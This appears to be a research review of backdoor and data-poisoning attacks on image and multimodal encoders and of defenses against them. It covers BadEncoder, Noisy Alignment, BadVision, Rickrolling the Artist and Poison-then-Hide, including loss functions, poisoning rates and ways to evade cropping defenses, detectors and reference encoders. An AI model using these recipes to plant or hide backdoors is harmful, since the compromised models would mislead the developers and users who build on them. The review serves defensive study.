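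Dai and colleagues argue that PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder work only when the target category is absent from the encoder's training data, because clean images of that category, such as trucks, would otherwise interfere. The original results contradict this. CorruptEncoder reached 96.2% when the encoder and the classifier used the same 100 categories, and PoisonedEncoder's backdoor targeted airplanes, one of CIFAR-10's ten categories. The decline that Chen and colleagues saw in late training is a more plausible explanation for CorruptEncoder, since 600 epochs would give the backdoor more time to fade, but Dai and colleagues did not test this.

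On ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues found that Noisy Alignment succeeded about 85% of the time with MoCo v2 and close to 100% with the other three methods, so its high success rates don't depend on one team's setup. The patch attack did no better than chance. They attribute this to the size of their patch, which they did not enlarge for the bigger images.

### The same idea with captions

An attack on CLIP doesn't need a composite, because a caption can take the place of the reference image. Chen and colleagues adapted Noisy Alignment to CLIP by putting the trigger on images of other things and giving them captions that name the target. This is essentially Carlini and Terzis's backdoor. Chen and colleagues poisoned 250 of 50,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, which is 0.5% (the paper prints 0.05%) and 50 times the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis used.

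The attack succeeded 100% of the time on a fine-tuned CLIP model and 99% on a fine-tuned SigLIP, a similar image-text model. On a CLIP model trained from scratch, it succeeded 93.1% of the time, but that model's accuracy was only 16.2%. Success was 87.1% when the triggered images showed the target category and 100% when they showed other things, which supports the argument about suppression.

Zhang and colleagues addressed a different weakness. Patched images captioned "a photo of a Rottweiler" link the trigger to the word, but a classifier trained on images relies on the features of actual Rottweilers. If the training data has few captioned pictures of the breed, the model may never link the word to the dog's appearance. CorruptEncoder's version for CLIP therefore uses half of its poisoned pairs to link the trigger to the word and the other half to link the word to pictures of the dog.

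They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch on 500,000 pairs, 500 of them poisoned (0.1%), and tested them with a linear probe. The attack's success rate rose from 0% with Carlini and Terzis's method to 57% for Rottweilers, and from 0.1% to 89% for lorikeets. For street signs, where the original method already reached 94%, the gain was less than four points.

### Could developers change the cropping?

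An obvious defense against composites is to prevent crops that show only one side. Chen and colleagues required every crop to cover at least 80% of the image, so any crop of a composite includes parts of both pictures. This cut Noisy Alignment's success rate from 82.3% to 0.5%, but it also cut accuracy on clean images from 66.1% to 42.9%. Much of the training's value comes from small crops, which force an encoder to recognize a dog from its head or legs alone.

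Zhang and colleagues proposed a milder change called localized cropping. It takes the first crop as usual, enlarges that region by a fraction $\delta$, and takes the second crop from within the enlarged region. Crops can still be small, but the two views come from neighboring parts of the image, so they usually fall on the same side of a composite.

| Attack | Cropping | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
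|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Alignment | Usual | 66.1% | 82.3% |
| Noisy Alignment | At least 80% of the image | 42.9% | 0.5% |
| Noisy Alignment | None | 36.1% | 0.9% |
| CorruptEncoder | Usual | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| CorruptEncoder | Localized, $\delta=0.2$ | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| CorruptEncoder | Localized, $\delta=0.3$ | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | Localized, $\delta=0.5$ | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | None | 31.1% | 2.0% |
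| PoisonedEncoder, CIFAR-10 | Usual | 71.5% | 8 of 10 trials |
| PoisonedEncoder, CIFAR-10 | None | 39.1% | 1 of 10 trials |

Localized cropping at $\delta=0.2$ lowered accuracy by about five points, far less than the alternatives did. But the defense is sensitive to $\delta$, and most of the protection was gone by $\delta=0.5$. Zhang and colleagues also tried ContrastiveCrop, which centers crops on the region the encoder identifies as important. It left the attack's success rate at 90.8%, because that region of a composite includes both the object and the trigger.

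Developers could instead keep the usual crops and try to remove composites from the data. Liu and colleagues grouped the training images by their pixel values and discarded the four tightest groups, one for each of PoisonedEncoder's arrangements. This worked well, but when they cropped each photograph slightly before joining it to another, the filter missed nearly all the composites and the attack still often succeeded. Searching for any joined pictures would also flag harmless images, since people post side-by-side photographs for many reasons.

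Neither team tested its cropping defense against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might paste the trigger right next to the object, so that even neighboring crops could contain one without the other. They could also go back to pasting the patch onto the target object. That attack seems to work mainly when both views contain the patch, which localized cropping would make more common.

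## Do downstream models inherit a poisoned encoder's behavior?

Most developers download an image encoder instead of training one, then build a classifier, a search engine or a chatbot on top of it. A backdoor in the encoder can therefore reach systems whose own training data is clean. Whether the backdoor still works in those systems depends on what the developer builds and how much they retrain the encoder.

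### How clean labels lead to a wrong answer

Suppose a developer freezes a downloaded encoder and trains a classifier on its outputs, using correctly labeled photographs of trucks, ships and animals. The encoder maps truck photographs to one region of embedding space, and the classifier learns to label that region "truck." If the encoder also maps every image with a white square to that region, the classifier will label those images "truck" too. The developer's photographs contain no white squares, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

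For a linear classifier, a short calculation shows when the trigger is certain to work. Let $r$ be the embedding of an ordinary truck photograph and $z$ the embedding of a triggered image. Write $s_k$ for the classifier's score for category $k$ and $w_k$ for its weights, and let $m$ be the smallest lead that "truck" has over any other category at $r$. Then for every other category $k$,

$$s_{\text{truck}}(z)-s_k(z)\ge m-\|w_{\text{truck}}-w_k\|\,\|z-r\|$$

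If the right-hand side is positive for every $k$, the triggered image gets the label "truck." The calculation applies only if the classifier has a truck category. The guarantee also fails if the classifier mislabels the original truck photograph, which makes $m$ negative, or if retraining moves $z$ too far from $r$.

### Building the backdoor into the weights

In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) used this mechanism to attack encoders that had already been trained. The attacker needs unlabeled images and at least one reference image of the target category, but not the data the victim will use later.

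The attacker starts from the clean encoder $f$ and fine-tunes it into a backdoored encoder $f'$. With one trigger $e$ and one reference image $x_r$, the loss is $L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$, where

$$L_0=-\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{sim}(f'(x\oplus e),f'(x_r))\right]$$

$$L_1=-\mathrm{sim}(f'(x_r),f(x_r))$$

$$L_2=-\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{sim}(f'(x),f(x))\right]$$

The first term pulls triggered images toward the reference image. The second keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it, so a later classifier will still recognize it. The third does the same for ordinary images, which keeps the encoder useful and the backdoor hidden.

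Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 encoder on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, then used 50,000 unlabeled images to implant a backdoor in it. The trigger was a white square covering about a tenth of each image. They then trained a small neural network on the encoder's outputs to classify STL-10 images, using clean labels. This classifier labeled 99.73% of triggered test images "truck." A classifier built on the clean encoder did so for 10.38%, about chance for ten categories. Accuracy on clean images was 76.2% with the backdoor and 76.1% without it.

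All three terms mattered. Attack success fell to 9.5% without $L_0$ and to 59.2% without $L_1$. Without $L_2$, it fell to 9.1% and clean accuracy dropped to 50.1%, because the encoder had become so poor that the classifier mislabeled the reference image.

The attack also worked on OpenAI's original CLIP model. On STL-10, it succeeded 99.8% of the time with a trained classifier and 99.96% with zero-shot classification. One encoder can also carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues used three triggers aimed at three datasets and reached success rates of 93% to 100%.

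### When the categories don't match

The choice of reference image can decide whether the attack works. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photographs from the web. One gave the 99.73% success rate, but the other two gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the downstream classifier misclassified them. Using all three together raised the success rate to 99.2%, so an attacker who can't test the victim's classifier can use several photographs.

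An attacker can't make up for a missing category this way. If someone uses the same encoder to classify skin diseases, no region of embedding space has the label "truck." The trigger would probably still cause errors, since it gives very different images similar embeddings, but the attacker would no longer control which label those images got.

### Why poisoned data gives a weaker connection

BadEncoder's loss specifies which features the encoder should give triggered images, whereas an attacker who only adds data has to rely on training to produce useful ones. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, compared the two approaches using CIFAR-10 encoders. BadEncoder succeeded about 99% of the time on each of three downstream datasets. Saha and colleagues' data-only patch attack succeeded 38% of the time on STL-10, 66% on road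 signs and 82% on house numbers. To get even these results, Han and colleagues raised the poisoning rate and used more than half of the target category's images.

A backdoor in an encoder trained on captioned images can work in one use of the encoder and fail in another. Carlini and Terzis found that targeted poisoning fooled a linear probe exactly when it fooled zero-shot classification. But a patch backdoor could fool zero-shot classification without fooling the linear probe, and they did not determine why.

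A likely explanation is that the poisoned pairs link the trigger to a word, while a linear probe learns its categories from photographs. Triggered images might be close to the caption "a photo of a basketball" but still some distance from real basketball photographs. Zhang and colleagues designed their CLIP attack to close this gap.

### Does the backdoor survive fine-tuning?

The linear classifier calculation assumes that the encoder doesn't change. Developers who adapt an encoder to medical or satellite images often retrain all its layers, which can move triggered images away from the target. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an older attack, Latent Backdoor, that succeeded 99% of the time when the victim froze part of the model and 0% when the victim retrained every layer.

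Han and colleagues fine-tuned BadEncoder's encoders on a set of clean images 5% the size of the original training data. They also tried distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. The table shows how often triggered images still got the target label. The clean-encoder figures come from Jia and colleagues, who used nearly the same setup.

| Downstream dataset | Clean encoder | BadEncoder | After fine-tuning | After distillation into a new encoder |
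|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10.4% | 99.7% | 22.5% | 11.9% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 2.8% | 98.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 37.5% | 99.1% | 37.1% | 35.0% |

Fine-tuning left a clear remnant of the backdoor only on STL-10. On SVHN, a clean encoder produces about the same attack success rate as the poisoned one because the target digit is the most common one in the dataset, so the SVHN results are not good evidence that the backdoor partly survived.

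Newer attacks prepare for fine-tuning in advance. In Poison-then-Hide, the attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a clean model on data similar to the victim's, and designs a trigger that works on those copies but not on the original. The attacker then trains the model on the expected task and the backdoor together. Finally, the attacker suppresses the backdoor by adding this loss on triggered images, where $s_t$ is the score for the target category:

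$$\max\left(0,\;2+s_t-\max_{k\ne t}s_k\right)$$

The loss reaches zero only when some other category outscores the target by at least 2, so the published model handles triggered images normally. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores the backdoor.

In one test, the attacker used aerial photographs from one dataset to plant a backdoor in a ResNet-50 model, and the victim fine-tuned the whole model on another dataset. The trigger still changed the label to "parking lot" for 87.5% of images from other categories, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier attack. The advantage was much smaller on tissue slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data. There, the new attack changed 71.8% of "tumor" results to "no tumor", and the best earlier attack changed 63.3%. That task has only two categories, so any trigger that disrupts tumor detection will look successful.

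Jin and colleagues found that training on the expected task along with the backdoor was essential, possibly because a model that already performs the task well needs to change less during fine-tuning. The attacker therefore has to predict the victim's task and collect suitable data. The researchers don't claim that the backdoor would transfer to unrelated tasks.

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the parts of a model that fine-tuning barely changes. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) applies this to vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. The attacker identifies those parts and alters only them. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on LIBERO, a simulated robotics benchmark, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack called BadVLA. On real robots, the rates were 79.8% and 36.6%.

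### Does it pass through distillation?

A student trained only on clean images is never trained on its teacher's responses to the trigger. It could still inherit the backdoor if the teacher's behavior on clean images carried enough information about it, but the results in the table suggest this didn't happen with BadEncoder. When Han and colleagues started the student from random weights, the attack success rate on STL-10 was close to that of a clean encoder. When they started it from the poisoned encoder's weights, 24.4% of attacks still succeeded, so most of the surviving backdoor probably came from the student's initial weights.

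Two details limit how far these results apply to ordinary distillation. Han and colleagues had already fine-tuned the teacher encoder on clean data, so distillation was only part of the defense. The students also had the same architecture as the teacher, whereas developers often use distillation to get a smaller model. A smaller student would normally start from new weights, which should favor the defender, but Han and colleagues didn't test one.

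*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) argues that a backdoor passes to the student only if its trigger already occurs naturally in the clean images. An attacker who controls the teacher's training can search for such a pattern instead of inventing a patch. Normal distillation then trains the student on the teacher's responses to that pattern. *BackWeak* (2025) instead fine-tunes the teacher with a faint trigger that has almost no effect on a clean model. Its attacker doesn't know the victim's distillation method but has data from the same distribution as the victim's.

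Distillation can also give a student model a backdoor that its teacher never had. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) added a trigger to images and manipulated them until a clean teacher gave them the attacker's label. The student learned to associate the trigger with that label, so even a clean teacher doesn't make unchecked distillation data safe.

### From encoders to chatbots that see

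Vision-language models answer questions about images by passing an image encoder's outputs to a language model. Developers often freeze the encoder while training the rest, as they did with LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe this as the typical way to use CLIP. Freezing the encoder prevents fine-tuning from removing a backdoor in it, which is the main risk to the backdoor in classifiers. But an attacker has more difficulty controlling a vision-language model's output. A classifier may use an embedding of about 500 numbers just to choose a label, while a vision-language model can use more than 40,000 numbers from the encoder to describe the whole scene.

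Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, designed BadVision for this purpose. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, such as a cat on a rug, and wants the language model to describe it whenever the trigger is present. With the clean encoder $f$ frozen, the attacker first looks for a faint pattern $\Delta$ that already moves other images toward the target:

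$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{sim}(f(x\oplus\Delta),f(x_t))\right]$$

The trigger $\Delta$ can change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. The attacker then keeps $\Delta$ fixed and fine-tunes the encoder to bring triggered images even closer to the target, while preserving its outputs for clean images. Because the trigger already brings images closer to the target, the weights need to change less. An extra loss term trains the encoder to ignore other faint patterns, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

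Liu and Zhang altered the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA and the EVA encoder used in MiniGPT-4, using only 5,000 unlabeled images. They counted an attack as successful if the model's caption contained the main subject of the target image. On five image collections, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with LLaVA and 98% to 99% with MiniGPT-4. Without any change to the encoder, the faint pattern succeeded 10% to 53% of the time with LLaVA and at most 3% with MiniGPT-4. BadEncoder, adapted to the same task, worked on MiniGPT-4 but averaged only 2.2% success on LLaVA and damaged its normal performance.

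The language model responds as if the false image were real. In one example, LLaVA described a photograph of a bus as a painting of the Mona Lisa in a museum. Across eight benchmarks, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6%, while scores on clean images fell by only 1.4 points. On two of the benchmarks, LLaVA still answered nearly 35% of questions correctly, but more than a third of the questions were yes-or-no, and it got only 54% of those right. Its accuracy on open-ended questions was 14.7%.

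The same encoder also worked in a larger version of LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The attack succeeded 100% of the time without further training by the attacker.

Poisoned data had far less effect in Liu and Zhang's tests. They used Carlini and Terzis's method on a ViT-B/32 CLIP model, and the average similarity between triggered images and the target image rose only from 0.232 to 0.265. This shows that the method can't reproduce the details of one chosen picture, which it wasn't designed to do. A poisoned encoder might still make a vision-language model name the wrong kind of object, but checking that would require a different test.

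### Making a safety filter block a harmless picture

The safety filter distributed with Stable Diffusion 1.4 compares an image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of unsafe concepts, and flags the image if any similarity is too high. This is close to zero-shot classification, so a poisoned CLIP model can affect the filter without further training.

Carlini and colleagues tested this with the ViT-B/32 CLIP model from their LAION-400M simulation. For each of ten harmless images, they used the same method as for mislabeling photographs, but chose 1,000 captions (0.00025% of the data) that were labeled unsafe in the dataset's records. The filter flagged nine of the ten.

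With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The attack affects only the chosen pictures and uses no trigger. It could get a particular logo or portrait blocked, but the result doesn't show that an attacker could get unsafe images past the filter.

### Altering the text encoder of a generator

Many text-to-image generators also depend on a downloaded encoder, the one that reads the prompt. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion and left every other part unchanged. Starting with a clean encoder $E$, they trained a copy $\tilde E$ with this loss:

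$$L=\mathbb{E}_w\left[d(E(w),\tilde E(w))\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_v\left[d(E(y_t),\tilde E(v\oplus t))\right]$$

Here $w$ and $v$ are ordinary prompts, $t$ is the trigger, $y_t$ is the attacker's prompt and $d$ is the negative of cosine similarity. The first part preserves normal behavior. The second makes the encoding of any triggered prompt similar to that of the attacker's prompt, so the generator works normally but follows the attacker's prompt instead of the user's.

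The trigger can be a single character, such as a Cyrillic "о," which looks the same as a Latin "o" but is a different letter to the computer. In one example, replacing the letter turned a request for boats on a lake into pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Another version of the attack changes one attribute, such as the style, and keeps the rest of the prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the character into people's prompts through a tool meant to improve them.

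Adding one backdoor took less than two minutes and required only a collection of English text. The backdoor will probably last, since people who use these text encoders usually don't fine-tune them.

### Damage without the trigger

Altering the text encoder can also affect people who never use the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, used the same method to make the character "6" produce black-and-white pictures. When they asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the generator produced a color picture.

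They call this semantic drift and measure it for a prompt $x$ as

$$1-\mathrm{sim}(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{backdoored}}(x))$$

In a comparison of 120 prompts related to the target with 120 neutral ones, the related prompts drifted 9.43 times as much on average when the target was black-and-white style, 3.17 times as much for blurry style and 1.50 times as much for dogs. For some black-and-white prompts, the similarity between the picture and the prompt fell by about 0.10, or a third of its usual value.

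Chen and Zhu attribute the drift to a conflict between two parts of the training loss. One pulls all kinds of triggered prompts toward the target, while the other is meant to keep clean prompts in place. The conflict mostly affects prompts close to the target. Standard tests miss this damage because they average over many prompts, few of which mention the target.

The evidence is weaker for objects than for styles. With dogs as the target, related and neutral prompts showed no significant difference in how well the pictures matched ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu point to larger losses among the worst-affected dog prompts, but the gap was small, and at the most extreme 1% the neutral prompts did slightly worse. They also found little drift when an attacker trained only the embedding of one new word in the text encoder.

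They reported similar drift in an image encoder trained on data poisoned with Noisy Alignment. When the target was a lorikeet, the embeddings of clean bird pictures moved more than those of unrelated pictures. But the researchers used the unrelated pictures to line up the clean and poisoned encoders' embeddings, which would make those pictures appear more stable even without a backdoor.

### Which links start from poisoned data?

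Researchers have shown that poisoned training data can affect downstream classifiers and a safety filter. For vision-language models and generators, the inherited backdoors described above were all created by altering the encoder directly. Yao and colleagues planted a text trigger using captions alone, but they tested it in image search, where the encoder only has to rank pictures.

| Downstream use | Starting from poisoned data | Starting from a tampered encoder |
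|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | About 50% with a patch (Carlini and Terzis) | 99.96% on STL-10 (Jia and colleagues) |
| Classifier on a frozen encoder, different dataset | 72% on pets and 89% on flowers (Zhang and colleagues) | 99.73% on STL-10 (Jia and colleagues) |
| Classifier after clean fine-tuning of the encoder | 5% on road signs, down from 66% (Han and colleagues) | 87.5% on aerial photographs (Jin and colleagues) |
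| Safety filter | 9 of 10 chosen images, no trigger (Carlini and colleagues) | Not tested in these studies |
| Vision-language model | Not tested; embeddings barely moved toward a chosen image (Liu and Zhang) | 98% to 100% (Liu and Zhang) |
| Generator with a downloaded text encoder | Not tested in these studies | Works with one character (Struppek and colleagues) |

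## Can a user detect or clean a poisoned encoder?

Most backdoor detectors need more than someone who downloads an image encoder has. The user usually gets little besides the weights, so they can't search the training data for poison, and the encoder has no list of classes to check one by one. They do have their own images and can download other encoders for comparison.

Detectors built for classifiers often rely on labels. Activation Clustering, for example, splits the training images of each class into two groups by their embeddings. If one group is much smaller than the other, it may contain the images with the trigger. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method can't work on unlabeled data, which has no classes to split.

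### Searching the training images

PatchSearch uses automatically formed groups instead of classes. It needs the training data, so it suits a developer, or a user whose encoder was trained on a public dataset. It first trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the images into 1,000 groups by their embeddings. For a given image, it finds the 60 × 60 pixel square that did most to put the image in its group. It then pastes that square onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the same group. A square containing a trigger moves many more images than one containing an ordinary feature such as fur.

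To save time, PatchSearch tests two images per group in each round and drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the groups, so it scores only about 6% of the dataset. It then uses the 20 most suspicious squares to train a classifier that checks every image.

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on ImageNet-100 with a patch on 0.5% of the images, about 650. Using a ResNet-18 encoder trained with BYOL, PatchSearch found 98% of the poisoned images and removed about 1,115 images in total, fewer than 500 of them clean. With MoCo v2, the backdoor was too weak for PatchSearch to find, so they had to search with a different encoder that was easier to attack.

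PatchSearch did much worse against Noisy Alignment, the attack that joins two photographs. Chen and colleagues, who developed that attack, found that the method removed 38,710 images, almost a third of ImageNet-100, and still missed more than half of the poisoned images. The attack succeeded 61% of the time after retraining with MoCo v2.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) introduced DECREE, which needs only the encoder and some clean images. It searches for a small patch that gives very different images nearly the same embedding. Let $p$ be the pattern and $a$ a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, so that the altered image is $x'=(1-a)\odot x+a\odot p$. In the version that Jin and colleagues describe, DECREE minimizes

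$$\frac{\|a\|_1}{HW}+10\max\left(0,\;0.99-\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(f(x'_i),f(x'_j))\right)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width, and the bar is an average over pairs of images. (The formula leaves out a small term that smooths the mask.) The first part keeps the patch small, and the second requires an average similarity of at least 0.99. A clean encoder should need a large patch to reach that level. Jin and colleagues call an encoder backdoored if the patch covers less than 10% of the image. For comparison, a 50 × 50 trigger covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image.

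In its developers' tests, DECREE classified encoders as clean or backdoored with more than 95% accuracy in most cases.

### Checking each image as it arrives

DeDe (Hou, Li and Yao, 2025) looks for triggered images instead of backdoored encoders. It trains a decoder to fill in hidden parts of an image from the visible parts and the suspect encoder's embedding. If an incoming photograph of a dog has the embedding of a banana, the decoder should fill in the gaps badly, and a large pixel error marks the image as suspicious.

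A decoder can also reconstruct an image well without using the embedding, by copying from the visible parts. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested this on 32 × 32 pixel road signs in *DEFUSE*, a paper on a rival method. When the trigger was only 4 pixels wide, the decoder reconstructed triggered images almost perfectly and detection got worse, although the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

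### The same detectors on larger images

In their 2025 paper on Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues tested DECREE and DeDe on two datasets. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered image higher than a random clean one. Guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Attack | DECREE, CIFAR-10 | DECREE, ImageNet-100 | DeDe, CIFAR-10 | DeDe, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
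| BadEncoder | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Patch on one category | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Most of the scores on ImageNet-100 are close to chance. DECREE was designed to judge whole encoders, and scoring single images is harder. But even when judging whole encoders, it missed one of the three backdoored encoders on CIFAR-10 and all of them on ImageNet-100. SCAn, a detector for labeled data, identified the poisoned class every time on CIFAR-10 and never on ImageNet-100.

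Image size is a plausible cause. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, which makes the search for a trigger and the pixel-by-pixel reconstruction harder. But the datasets also differ in their number of categories, and the test didn't separate the two factors. The researchers also had an interest in showing that their attack was hard to detect, although DECREE did no better against the older attacks.

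### Distilling on clean images

A user can also skip detection and distill the suspect encoder into a new one, using clean images. Saha and colleagues did this with a method called CompRess. For each image, it measures how similar the teacher's embedding is to those of a fixed set of other images, and turns the similarities into probabilities $p_i$. The student's embedding gives a second set, $q_i$, and training minimizes the difference between them:

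$$\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The table shows the results for MoCo v2 encoders with 1% of ImageNet-100 poisoned. False positives are again out of a possible 4,950.

| Encoder | Clean images used | False positives | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | None | 1,683 | 50.1% |
| Distilled | 25% of the dataset | 38 | 44.6% |
| Distilled | 10% | 45 | 38.3% |
| Distilled | 5% | 54 | 32.1% |

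An encoder that was never poisoned gives about 23 false positives, so even the smallest clean set removed nearly all of the backdoor. But accuracy fell by 5.5 points with about 32,000 clean images and by 18 points with about 6,000. Distillation also reduced Noisy Alignment's success to below 1%, again with a large loss of accuracy. The loss could be worse for an encoder trained on billions of images, because few users have a clean set that covers everything it has learned.

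### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that large encoders trained separately tend to place the same images near each other. The paper reports this similarity among eight models with different designs and training methods, and almost none among untrained copies of the same models. If a suspect encoder places a photograph near images of bananas while trusted encoders place it near images of dogs, the photograph may contain a trigger.

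Embeddings from different encoders have different lengths and can't be compared directly. The method therefore passes the suspect embedding and those of $K$ reference encoders through a small transformer, which converts them into comparable vectors $h^s$ and $h^{r_1},\dots,h^{r_K}$. It then calculates an energy $E$, which is low when the vectors match:

$$-E=\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}(h^s,h^{r_k})+\beta$$

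Training sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ along with the transformer's weights, using only clean images. The network learns to distinguish matched examples, in which all the embeddings come from one image, from mismatched examples, in which some come from another image. The user therefore needs no labels and no examples of the trigger.

The researchers also proved a result about an ideal energy function, $E^*=-\log p(z^s\mid z^r)$, where $z^s$ is the suspect encoder's embedding and $z^r$ stands for all the reference embeddings. For matched pairs, the average of $E^*$ is the entropy $H(z^s\mid z^r)$, the uncertainty about the suspect embedding that remains once the references are known. For pairs from unrelated images, it is at least $H(z^s)$. The difference between these entropies is the mutual information $I$, so

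$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*]\ge I(z^s;z^r)$$

The more the references reveal about the suspect embedding, the further apart the two averages must be.

This doesn't guarantee that the method will detect a backdoor, because the mismatched pairs in the proof come from randomly chosen images, while an attacker chooses the target. A trigger that turns Rottweilers into Dobermans would cause much less disagreement than one that turns dogs into bananas. A second result gives a minimum AUC of $1-2e^{-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2}$, where $\gamma$ is the gap between the averages and $\kappa$ measures how widely energies vary. To guarantee an AUC of 0.9, the gap would have to be almost five times $\kappa$. The paper notes that a suitable $\kappa$ always exists if energies stay within a fixed range, but this $\kappa$ is so large that the formula gives a minimum below zero.

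The experimental results are stronger evidence. With DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP 2 as references, the new method had an average AUC of 0.94 for seven attacks on a DINO ViT-B/16 encoder and 0.95 for two attacks on a CLIP ViT-B/16 model. Two other detectors each did better than the new method on one model but poorly on the other. Beatrix, an older detector, had an AUC of 0.97 on DINO and 0.59 on CLIP, while a detector designed for CLIP had 1.00 on CLIP and 0.31 on DINO.

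A second version of the network repairs embeddings by moving them toward values that fit the references. On DINO, it reduced the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. The researchers planted all these backdoors by further training finished encoders, and in the DINO experiments they added a loss term that preserved normal behavior. The results therefore don't show how well the method works on an encoder backdoored by poisoned data during its original training.

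### Turning embeddings back into pictures

DEFUSE also works on single images, but it uses an image generator to make the mismatch visible. Chen and colleagues fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL to accept the suspect encoder's embedding in place of a written prompt. A linear layer converts the embedding into four vectors, and these enter the generator through cross-attention, as the words of a prompt normally would. Given an incoming image $x$, the generator $g$ draws a picture from the embedding $f(x)$, and a reference encoder $\phi$ compares that picture with the original:

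$$s(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(g(f(x)))\big)$$

For a clean photograph of a dog, the generator produces a different dog and the score is high. If a trigger has moved the embedding to "banana," the generator produces a banana and the score is low. Comparing pixels, as DeDe does, works less well because two pictures of dogs can differ in almost every pixel. For a patch backdoor in CLIP, pixel distance gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.997 for similarity in DINOv2's embeddings.

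The researchers tested seven attacks on CLIP and ResNet-18 encoders, using full-size images. DEFUSE detected 76% to 98% of the images with a trigger, and 77% to 92% of the images it flagged had one. DeDe did little better than chance against most of the attacks.

About half of the test images had a trigger, so the precision was higher than it would be in normal use. Judging by the figures, DEFUSE also flagged about 8% of clean images in its best case, the patch attack on CLIP. If one image in 1,000 had a trigger, a user would get roughly 80 false alarms for each real one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers.

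The same problem appeared when the researchers used DEFUSE to filter training data that was 1% poisoned, with a limit of discarding a tenth of the images. DEFUSE stopped the patch attack on CLIP completely, but BadCLIP still succeeded 73% of the time and the patch attack on ResNet-18 49% of the time. Adding a classifier like PatchSearch's, trained with 10,000 clean images, reduced the success rate of all four tested attacks to 0.1% or less.

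DEFUSE held up fairly well against attackers who knew about it. When attackers added noise designed to raise the score, the AUC fell to 0.78, but adding random noise to blur the effect brought it back to 0.90. Poisoning up to 30,000 images, about 3% of the generator's fine-tuning data, made little difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generator's earlier training keeps it from learning the false association.

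### Are the reference encoders clean?

Both 2026 methods assume that the user has at least one trustworthy encoder. DEFUSE depends on a single one. If DINOv2 had been poisoned with the same trigger and target as the suspect encoder, it would treat both the triggered dog and the generated banana as bananas, and the score would be high.

The Platonic Defense can use several references. Chen and colleagues used four (DINOv2, SigLIP 2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec) to test what happens when an attacker corrupts some of them. The table shows the results after repair.

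| Corrupted references | Attack success | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.5% |
| One, other than SigLIP 2 | 0% | 59–60% |
| SigLIP 2 | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Two, without SigLIP 2 | 0–0.5% | 49–53% |
| SigLIP 2 and one other | 46–78% | 4–7% |
| Three, without SigLIP 2 | 3.9% | 34.3% |
| SigLIP 2 and two others | 68–96% | Below 1% |
| All four | 100% | 0% |

The damage depends more on which encoder the attacker corrupts than on how many. Corrupting SigLIP 2 alone did more damage than corrupting the other three together, so the network evidently relies heavily on it. SigLIP 2 is also one of only two references in the method's default setup.

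An attacker might not have to corrupt the references separately, because one published picture can end up in several web datasets. If the suspect encoder and its references all learned the same trigger, their embeddings would match and the energy would stay low. None of the tests used references trained on the same poisoned data. The composites from Noisy Alignment also gave a CLIP model a backdoor that worked 91.3% of the time, which is some reason for concern, though the experiment was small. Nobody has measured whether self-supervised encoders need 0.5% poison at every scale. If they do, an attacker would have to place more than 8 million images in a dataset the size of DINOv3's.

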